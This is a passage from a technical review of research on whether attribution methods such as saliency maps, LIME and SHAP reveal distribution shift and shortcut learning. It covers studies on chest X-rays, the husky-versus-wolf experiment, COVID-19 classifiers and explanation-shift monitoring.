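Users see the picture and not the ranking, so similarity is the more relevant measure for them. By that measure, LIME and KernelSHAP maps changed noticeably with the digit and ImageNet networks, but much less with the network for birds and dogs. But a user could recognise the change only by comparing the map with one from a suitable network, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A radiologist whose model has moved to a new hospital has only one model and one map, so can't make that comparison. The mismatch between hospitals is also far smaller than the one between digits and shirts,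 and would presumably change the map less.

### The three other faults

The methods did best on the misleading background. The network had learned to use it, because it sorted pictures of plain sky and plain bamboo, with no animal in them, with 97% accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions with a mask that covered only the background and weighted it by the attributions the background received on its own. The similarity ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, compared with almost zero for random maps. The scores depended on the mask, though, and VarGrad and one other method scored below 0.08 with a simpler mask that weighted the whole background equally. Still, the result fits the argument from inputs, since the network's output depended on the background.

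Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The maps for a mislabelled training image closely resembled those from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. Whether the maps revealed damaged weights depended on the method. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same map after the network's top layers were reset to random values, so a user of these methods could see a sensible heat map from a model that no longer works.

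### What 54 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated the model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

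In the unfamiliar-input condition, the model saw dogs of breeds it had never learned, so every label it gave had to be wrong. Participants didn't recommend the model, citing its wrong labels. They also rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, again relying overwhelmingly on the predictions.

The misleading background was a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs and the labels would have revealed little about the fault. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. The median ratings fell from 4 to 2 for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but some participants still recommended the model. The integrated gradients maps didn't help participants, who gave the faulty model a mean rating of 3.05 and the sound one 2.81.

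Adebayo and colleagues point out that the participants already knew dogs, and that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task where they have no expertise. This caveat is important because the participants could check a dog's breed by looking at the picture, while a doctor often can't check a prediction of sepsis until a day later. The doctor might pay more attention to an attribution chart than these participants did to the maps, but that wouldn't make the chart more informative.

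### Unfamiliar inputs inside the methods

LIME and SHAP create unfamiliar inputs even when the input being explained is familiar. To explain an ordinary photograph, LIME runs the model on copies with half the patches greyed out, and the training data probably contained nothing like them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that testing a model on unfamiliar inputs makes the resulting explanation depend partly on chance. Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, the software replaces it with a blank token and runs the model again. The model never saw a blank token while learning this task, so its answer depends on its random starting weights and on settings its designers chose for other reasons.

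Suppose two copies of such a model differ only in their random starting weights, and both give the word "excellent" a 95% chance of being positive. One copy gives the blank 50% and the other 80%. The word then contributes 45 percentage points in the first copy and 15 in the second, although both copies learned the same thing about it.

Earlier critics objected that when a prediction changes after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the change. Hase and colleagues are unconvinced, because for a given trained model the deletion plainly did cause the change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and here it partly reflects something else.

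In one study, researchers deleted random words from texts to test how much it matters what replaces them. On film reviews, the language model BERT was up to 10 points less accurate when they replaced the words with zeros than when they used BERT's own blank token, although the same information was missing. To remedy this, they included texts with most of the words blanked out in the training data. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on normal texts, averaged over six data sets.

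Retraining also changed how good the explanations appeared. On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the usual model's confidence by an average of 52 points, but the retrained model's by only 36. Some of LIME's apparent success with the usual model may therefore have come from that model's erratic response to blanks. Hase and colleagues don't claim that retraining completely removes the influence of chance.

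This is another source of false alarms, besides the sampling noise in SHAP, when attributions are used as a warning. The plain gradient avoids the problem because it uses only the model's behaviour right at the input, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises gradient methods for measuring only the response to tiny changes.

### Do explanations get worse under a shift?

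Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, compared the quality of explanations at familiar and new locations. They trained models on wildlife-camera photographs from three locations and tested them on photographs from a fourth. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, a common kind of saliency map that uses a network's last layers to draw a coarse heat map. To score a map, they took a blurred copy of the photograph and restored its pixels, starting with those the map ranked most important. The score is higher when the model's confidence in the correct class rises quickly. For an ordinarily trained model, it fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones.

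Their abstract says that explanations may become unreliable even when the model predicts correctly. For the photographs, the evidence is a few examples in which the map for a correctly classified animal also covers tree branches. The average scores apparently include wrong predictions too, and the model correctly classified only 46.1% of the photographs from new locations.

A second data set in the same paper supports the claim better. Li and colleagues took a model that predicted how much of each patch of land would be urban and compared its attributions with those of models that experts had verified. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement averaged 0.535 in regions the model had trained on and −0.113 in new ones. When Russia was the new region, agreement was −0.856, almost the reverse of the expert view, yet the prediction error was the smallest of the nine regions. Russia may simply have been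 easy to predict because little of its land was becoming urban, but the case shows that a model can predict accurately even when its explanations are poor.

Li and colleagues then propose a training method called Distributionally Robust Explanations. It blends two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations, and penalises the model if the blended photograph's map differs from a blend of the original photographs' maps. The model could avoid this penalty by spreading importance evenly over the image, so a second penalty prevents that. At new locations, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0% and the explanation score from 0.584 to 0.644.

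Other results in the paper are evidence against a link between better maps and better predictions, although this one could suggest it. An earlier method that also trains on explanations scored only 0.298 at new locations, about half the ordinary model's score, but was slightly more accurate, at 47.8%. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, similarly trained models to use the image regions that experts had marked. The models coped better with covariate shift, but their performance was not strongly related to how far their maps had moved towards those regions. Even a map that highlights the right region isn't good evidence that the model uses that region. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) recommends testing separately whether a map highlights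 the right region and whether it reflects what the model uses, based on a small case study with tumour scans.

Measured explanation quality often rises when a text model is tested on data unlike its training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. They scored five attribution methods by how much the model's confidence fell when they deleted the words ranked highest. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the score of one method, DeepLift, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. The score for randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's advantage over chance was therefore 0.04 on all three datasets. The explanations had not improved; its score rose because deleting even random words lowered the model's confidence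 more on the film reviews.

Li and colleagues' main results include no random maps for comparison, so part of the fall they measured could likewise come from how the model handles blurred images in a new setting. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, supports this concern by reviewing evidence that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort such scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also supports it, citing a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods depended on the replacement value. A shift clearly affects explanations, but researchers can't yet reliably measure how much worse it makes them.

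### A theorem about explanations and shift

Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a simplified explanation can fail badly after a modest shift. The theorem treats the explanation as a model that makes predictions itself, as LIME's linear model does. Call this simple model g and the ground-truth model f. P is the distribution of the training data, and the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The theorem makes three assumptions:

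1. The loss always lies between 0 and some maximum B.
2. On the training distribution, the average losses of f and g differ by at most a small amount ε.
3. There is a region A of the data in which the average loss of g exceeds that of f by at least δ.

Now let a fraction λ of the new data come from region A and the rest from the old distribution:

P′ = (1 − λ) P + λ P(· | A)

Then

average loss of g on P′ − average loss of f on P′ ≥ λδ − ε

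This follows because the excess loss of g is at least −ε on the old data and at least δ in region A, and P′ mixes the two in proportions 1 − λ and λ. For example, if B = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least 0.04.

Pan Li's description of the model as robust to this shift is generous, because the theorem guarantees only that the average loss of f changes by at most λB. In the example, this bound is 0.1, which is larger than the guaranteed gap. The theorem also shows only that a harmful shift exists, and a real hospital may change differently. The theorem applies less naturally to a saliency map, which doesn't predict anything.

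The theorem also doesn't cover truly unfamiliar inputs, because P′ only changes how often the cases already in P occur. P′ could describe a hospital that starts admitting more of an unusual group of patients, as long as the training data included some of them, but not one that admits a 90-year-old when the training data stop at 70. Even when the theorem applies, each patient's chart stays the same, so the user gets no warning.

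### Heat maps at a new hospital

A hospital mainly needs to know whether a saliency map can help staff spot wrong predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on 25,554 chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both networks on 12 possible findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, in other NIH patients and in patients at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

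They reduced each map to one number, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest takes up. An even map scores 1, and a map that concentrates on the chest scores higher. If a plausible map indicates a correct prediction, maps for correct findings should score higher than maps for false alarms.

The maps changed between hospitals. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps concentrated less on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps, however, concentrated more on the chest at Stanford, while in Hanoi they concentrated more on it for some findings and less for others. A change in the maps therefore didn't indicate whether the predictions had become less reliable.

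The scores were also poor at separating correct findings from false alarms. The table shows the AUROC for this task with the convolutional network. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence here is the distance between the model's output and its threshold for reporting a finding.

| Hospital | Concentration of the map on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
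| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector at the NIH from the model's confidence and the agreement between its outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. When they added the map score, the detector learned that predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The maps also carried some information in Hanoi, but the relationship was reversed, so adding the score made the detector worse there. Across both networks and all sites, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC. LIME and SHAP, which they ran on smaller samples, showed the same reversal for the convolutional network. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of findings at each hospital.

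In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the most confident half lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. Map concentration was a poor filter because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence somewhere in the chest, so its map looks just as sensible as that of a correct finding.

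The worst failure at Stanford was in detecting oedema, or fluid in the lungs. The convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it missed nearly every case. If the software drew heat maps only for positive findings, the missed cases would have had no heat map for oedema.

The study included no human readers, and a radiologist may notice things in a map that a single number leaves out. However, other recent work supports the same conclusion. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues in which the attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable on outside data while the model's probabilities became less trustworthy. These newer tests mostly confirm the 2020 results. They also show that a real change of hospital can measurably alter the maps without helping anyone find the errors.

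### Detectors built from attributions

Some researchers have nevertheless built working detectors of unfamiliar images from the same gradients that produce saliency maps. *GAIA* (2023) observes that many gradients in a network's inner layers are exactly zero for familiar images, and far fewer are zero for unfamiliar ones. One version of its detector measures the share of gradients that are not zero. The paper reports that, when detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar images, its method wrongly accepted 23% fewer unfamiliar images than advanced earlier methods on CIFAR10 and 45% fewer on CIFAR100, two standard sets of small photographs.

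This is consistent with the argument from inputs, but a user can't count the zeros in the inner layers by looking at a heat map. The test was also easier in one respect than detecting a change of hospital, because its unfamiliar images showed things the network had no label for, while an X-ray from Hanoi shows the same diseases as one from the United States.

*NERO* (2025), which describes a detector for medical images, comes closer to showing a difference that a person could see. In its two illustrated cases, the maps for familiar images had strong, focused spots around anatomical landmarks, while the maps for unfamiliar images were fainter and more spread out. These maps show selected inner channels of the network. The paper displays maps for both kinds of image together, but a clinician who saw only the faint map would need to know how bright maps for familiar images usually are to recognize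 the difference.

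## When does an attribution expose a mismatch?

Attributions are more useful before a model moves to a new setting, when its developers can still search it for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, like the message headers in the newsgroup classifier. Accuracy on held-out data rarely reveals a shortcut because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

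Suppose an X-ray classifier uses only a marker in the corner of the image, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. Its held-out accuracy is then also 95%. At a second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis and half the patients are ill, its accuracy would be 50%. A heat map that highlights the marker could let a radiologist foresee this drop before the model leaves the first hospital. This is compatible with the argument from inputs, because the model's use of the marker is a fact about f. The radiologist must already know how the marker relates to the diagnosis at the second hospital.

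### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

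They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

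| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

So at least 13 students named the cue only after seeing the explanations. Some might have named it on a second look anyway, but no comparison group answered twice without explanations to test this. Two of the students' ten examples were also errors that helped point to the cue, and their training had taught them that classifiers can pick up irrelevant cues.

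In another experiment from the same paper, closer to a real deployment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second newsgroup classifier after removing many irrelevant words by hand, then tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism. The original version was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on the web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so a developer who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, compared explanations from the two versions side by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. They also did well with a simpler explanation method, so seeing the influential words helped even without LIME.

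Such people could also improve the original classifier. They marked words for deletion over three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, and the retrained versions did much better on web pages outside their training data. This is probably the best evidence in favour of attributions, because the new setting was real and the explanations helped people fix the classifier.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that the models had instead learned to tell which collection an image came from. The disease was new and images were scarce, so all the positive X-rays might come from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network can score well on such data without learning to recognize the disease.

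The team rebuilt the models from their published descriptions and, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, audited hundreds of versions. Their university's Allen School (2021) reports that the networks still performed well on held-out images from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on outside images representing new hospitals. The team then trained networks on data from a single region, which should have contained fewer irrelevant differences to learn, but these networks also did correspondingly worse on outside images.

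Saliency maps suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should, but others highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

The team confirmed the finding in two ways. First, they used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images typically fooled the original models, so the models used the features that had changed. Second, the team swapped the written text between positive and negative X-rays and found that the models' performance depended on that text. In both checks, they changed the image and observed the effect on the prediction, which is stronger evidence than a bright spot on a map.

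This case is limited evidence that attributions can expose a mismatch on their own, because the researchers already suspected a shortcut, then saw accuracy fall on outside data, and only then used the maps to find the cause. The maps might have revealed the problem without those earlier signs, but Janizek told the Allen School that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many images.

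### What made these shortcuts easy to find

People could see the snow, the message headers and the letters on the X-rays. Each cue also occupied a distinct part of the input, and the people who found it had some reason to look for such a cue. Many shortcuts lack at least one of these advantages.

A model can use cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that neural networks can classify a person's sex and race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. A heat map could highlight the right region of the brain without showing a clinician what the cue is.

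Other cues are visible but not confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals curated. Sharpness is a property of the whole image. A network that uses it may well produce a map centred on the lungs, because the lungs have edges too, and that map would reassure a radiologist. DeGrave's example of a shortcut, a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers COVID-19 from that, would be similarly hard to spot.

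### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all these conditions in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their test with planted backgrounds two years earlier had assumed that the investigator already knew about the fault. In the 2022 paper, they considered an engineer who receives a finished network for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

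They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. To create a faulty network, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They then added the same cue to images the network had placed in other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the class with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

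For a known shortcut, the researchers used structural similarity, as in the 2020 study, to compare each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands, tag: faulty network | Hands, tag: sound network | Dogs, tag: faulty network | Dogs, tag: sound network | Hands, blur: faulty network |
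|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The faulty networks' maps highlighted the tag but mostly failed to highlight the blurred background, even though the investigators knew where it was. The sound networks' maps are more worrying because they also highlighted the tag, although those networks did not depend on it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better with the sound network than with the faulty one. A bright tag is therefore a reason to test the model, for example by swapping or removing the tag as DeGrave's team did, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

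For an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the engineer looks only at images without the cue. They compared the faulty network's maps of such images with a sound network's, reasoning that she would notice nothing if the two looked alike. For X-rays of hands and the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. Those lower values are weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps from these three methods did differ, and the numbers alone don't show that the engineer would miss the fault. That conclusion is still plausible because she has no sound network to compare with. Even if she had one, two sound networks with different random starting weights might also produce different maps.

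The paper then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". One group knew that there might be irrelevant cues and the other did not. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These were the median ratings:

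| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw the maps gave the faulty model a 3, while people without any explanation gave it a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily still go ahead with the model. A warning did not lower the rating further among people who saw maps. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone thinks to name it.

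*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score every type of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation carries information about the fault, but an engineer with a single model would still have to recognise that information.

The results also seem to conflict with the husky experiment, where many students who had not named snow at first did so after seeing the explanations. One likely reason is that Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photographs, so the students were certain to see snow. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag has to come across one by chance. If 2% of the images have a tag and she looks at the maps for 20 random images, her chance of seeing even one tagged image is

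1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

She would need 149 images for a 95% chance. Adebayo and colleagues add that she must also request the map for the right class. If the model treats the tag as evidence of pre-puberty, she has to request the map for the pre-puberty output.

Software can do some of the inspection. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), early audits sorted heat maps into clusters, which a person then inspected. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each image into meaningful regions and tabulates each region's average saliency over many images. This method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, so it should help with the 2% tag, provided the software separates the tag from its surroundings. In a test by Adebayo and colleagues, several standard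 ways of dividing an image isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur. LIME's patches could fail in the same way.

More recent audits compare a model's maps with those of a second model that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. These audits can detect cues that no person would see, but only for attributes that someone already suspects.

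### Does a plausible map go with a robust model?

A developer who finds a bad map might train the model until the map looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this approach, called explanation-guided learning, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. As a shortcut, they added a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten kinds of garment, a random shortcut would match in 10%.

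Without guidance, the networks behaved like the X-ray classifier with the marker. As the shortcut got stronger, their accuracy rose on images with the same shortcut and fell on images where the shortcut was random.

The guidance adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × guidance loss

Here λ sets the strength of the guidance. Two of the methods work on the map. One of them penalises any attribution outside the garment, so if E is a mask with ones on the garment and zeros elsewhere, and aᵢ is the share of the attribution at pixel i,

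guidance loss = Σ aᵢ (1 − Eᵢ)

The other method penalises the difference between the map and the mask. A third doesn't constrain the map, but also trains the network on copies of the images with everything except the garment blanked out. A fourth, which rarely helped, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions when the garment is missing.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that falls on the garment. The two methods that work on the attribution map raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. For each method, they reported results at the λ that gave the highest accuracy on those images, so the figures are more likely to overstate the benefit of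 guidance than understate it.

The networks trained on blanked-out images also relied more on the garment in a direct test, at least when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. The improvement was weaker for the tint, which also colours the garment and so remains after blanking. A shortcut that is not confined to one region of the image is therefore hard to remove as well as hard to see.

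In one case, a network that had learned from images with a 95% reliable square received all four kinds of guidance at once. It became more accurate, relied more on the garment and produced maps that concentrated more on it. But these maps were a less accurate account of what the network used than the original maps, which had looked worse because they highlighted the square. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by covering parts of the image in the order the map ranked them and checking how soon the prediction changed. They concluded that training had shifted the maps toward the garment more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

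The images were artificial and, according to the study, guidance on the map can help when experts base it on real causes. Still, the results agree with those of Viviano and colleagues on medical images. They imply that a sensible map is much weaker evidence that a model is free of shortcuts if the developer trained the model to produce sensible maps. An auditor would need to know how the developer trained the model, or test it on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

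### A faulty model and an unfamiliar setting

Even a successful audit finds a fault in the model, which is different from detecting that the current input or hospital is unfamiliar. Compare the classifier that relies on a corner marker with one that relies on the lungs. Suppose the new hospital uses the same markers but places them without regard to the diagnosis, and its patients' lungs look much the same.

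| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on the marker | Map highlights the marker; predictions mostly right | Map highlights the marker; predictions often wrong |
| Classifier that relies on the lungs | Map highlights the lungs; predictions mostly right | Map highlights the lungs; predictions mostly right |

The maps differ between the two classifiers but not between the two hospitals. A radiologist who sees a highlighted marker can conclude that the model is fragile, but not that it has already begun to fail, since she may be working at the original hospital, where it still works.

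If the new hospital doesn't use markers at all, its images contain no marker for a saliency map to highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network learned to rely on a patch that the researchers had added to its training images. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause. The paper found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images. In a table of symptoms, by contrast, SHAP and LIME can give a score to a missing symptom, because "absent" is one of the values a symptom can have. For images, the best time to look for a shortcut is before moving the model to the new hospital, while the images still contain the shortcut and the model's answers are still right.

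And many mismatches involve no shortcut. Michigan's sepsis model, for example, relied on fever, which is a genuine sign of sepsis.

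## Can changes in attributions across many inputs reveal a shift?

Charts with a long bar for fever presumably became much more common at Michigan when COVID-19 patients arrived. A team that stored every patient's attributions could have noticed the increase, even though a single such chart would not have looked odd to a clinician.

### How explanation shift works

Mougan and colleagues give the name explanation shift to a difference between the attributions on training data and those on new data. A team can measure it in five steps:

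1. Train the model as usual, but hold out some data from the same source.
2. Compute the SHAP values of the held-out data. These make a fairer reference than the training rows, which the model may have fitted too closely.
3. Compute the SHAP values of the new data with the same model.
4. Put both sets of SHAP values into one table, and label each row 0 if it is held-out and 1 if it is new.
5. Train a second model, the detector, to predict this label from the SHAP values, and test it on rows it has not seen.

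The detector's AUROC measures the size of the shift. It is 0.5 if the detector cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them completely. None of the steps requires true outcomes. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression as the detector because its coefficients show which features' contributions have changed.

The AUROC also depends on how many of the new rows are unusual. If half of the new rows come from the old population, even a perfect detector reaches only 0.75, because it can do no better than chance on those rows. In one of Mougan Navarro's tests on US income data, half of the new rows came from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, depending on the model and the detector.

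### A shift that leaves the predictions unchanged

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that adds two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap places. With the training data as background, the SHAP values are

φ₁ = x₁ − 0.5 and φ₂ = x₂ − 1.5

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
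| Range of x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Range of x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Range of predictions | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Mean prediction | 2 | 2 |
| Mean SHAP value of x₁ | 0 | +1 |
| Mean SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | −1 |

The predictions have exactly the same distribution before and after the shift, so a team monitoring only the predictions would miss it. The detector would separate the two sets because φ₁ is below 0.5 for practically every old row and above 0.5 for every new one.

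If the distribution of a model's predictions changes, the distribution of its SHAP values must change too, because each prediction is the sum of its SHAP values and a constant.

The example is a good argument against monitoring only predictions, but a plot of the inputs would also have revealed the shift, because x₁ had moved. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its input value, shifted and rescaled, so SHAP values can't show a change that isn't in the inputs.

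Another example from the same paper does better against simple checks of the inputs. The outcome is now roughly the product x₁x₂, and both features average zero. In training the features are unrelated, and in the new data they have a correlation of 0.2. Each feature taken alone looks the same as before. For a model that has learned the product, the two features share it equally:

φ₁ = φ₂ = ½ x₁x₂

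Correlated features tend to have the same sign, so the average product rises from 0 to 0.2 and each average SHAP value from 0 to 0.1. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 rows from each distribution and compared them one column at a time. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the inputs, which is no evidence of a change, and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for the SHAP values. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that a test of both inputs together could also find the new correlation.

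### Results against other monitors

Mougan Navarro compared explanation shift with several other monitors in two experiments. In one, he gradually increased the correlation between two features of synthetic data. In the other, he added a growing share of people from a group that was absent from the training data, without including group membership in the model's inputs. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the true size of the shift. A value of 1 means the reading rose in a straight line as the shift grew.

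| Monitor | Synthetic data | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier trained on the predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
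| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(Boosted trees are a model made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.)

Explanation shift is the only monitor that scores at least 0.98 throughout. But it beats a simple distance between predictions by at most 0.03, and checking each input separately worked just as well for the new group. The classifier trained on inputs scored only 0.18, probably more because of the type of classifier than because of the inputs. If it was a logistic regression, like the detector, it could not detect a change in correlation from the raw values, whereas a more flexible classifier could. The scores measure how steadily a monitor responds to a growing shift, not how often it would miss a real shift or raise a false alarm.

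The method's practical advantage is that it points to a cause. Mougan Navarro trained a model on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether young adults still lived at the same address as a year earlier, then applied it to 2018 data from each state. The detector's AUROC was below 0.70 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where the contribution of citizenship differed most. A team could use this result to decide what to investigate, but it would still not know whether the predictions for Puerto Ricans were worse.

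### What the method misses

Like a single chart, the method cannot detect concept drift, because concept drift does not change any patient's SHAP values. At Michigan, the detector might have detected the change in the mix of patients but not the change in what fever indicated.

Monitoring SHAP values also misses shifts in features the model does not use, because their SHAP values stay at zero. A team concerned that the model leaves out a relevant feature therefore has to monitor the raw records too.

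When new outcomes are available, a team can use SHAP values to help detect concept drift by training another model on those outcomes and comparing its SHAP values with the old model's. In Mougan Navarro's example, the outcome changes from roughly x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂². The distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions look the same before and after the change, but the two models' SHAP values differ.

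### A study in which SHAP importance stayed stable

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about SHAP. They argue that it can look misleadingly stable while a model's reliability collapses. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and boosted trees on five data sets:

- 7,214 records from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend
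- 1,000 German credit applications
- crime figures for 2,215 American communities
- 16,789 records from a US survey of consumer spending
- 25,000 synthetic records

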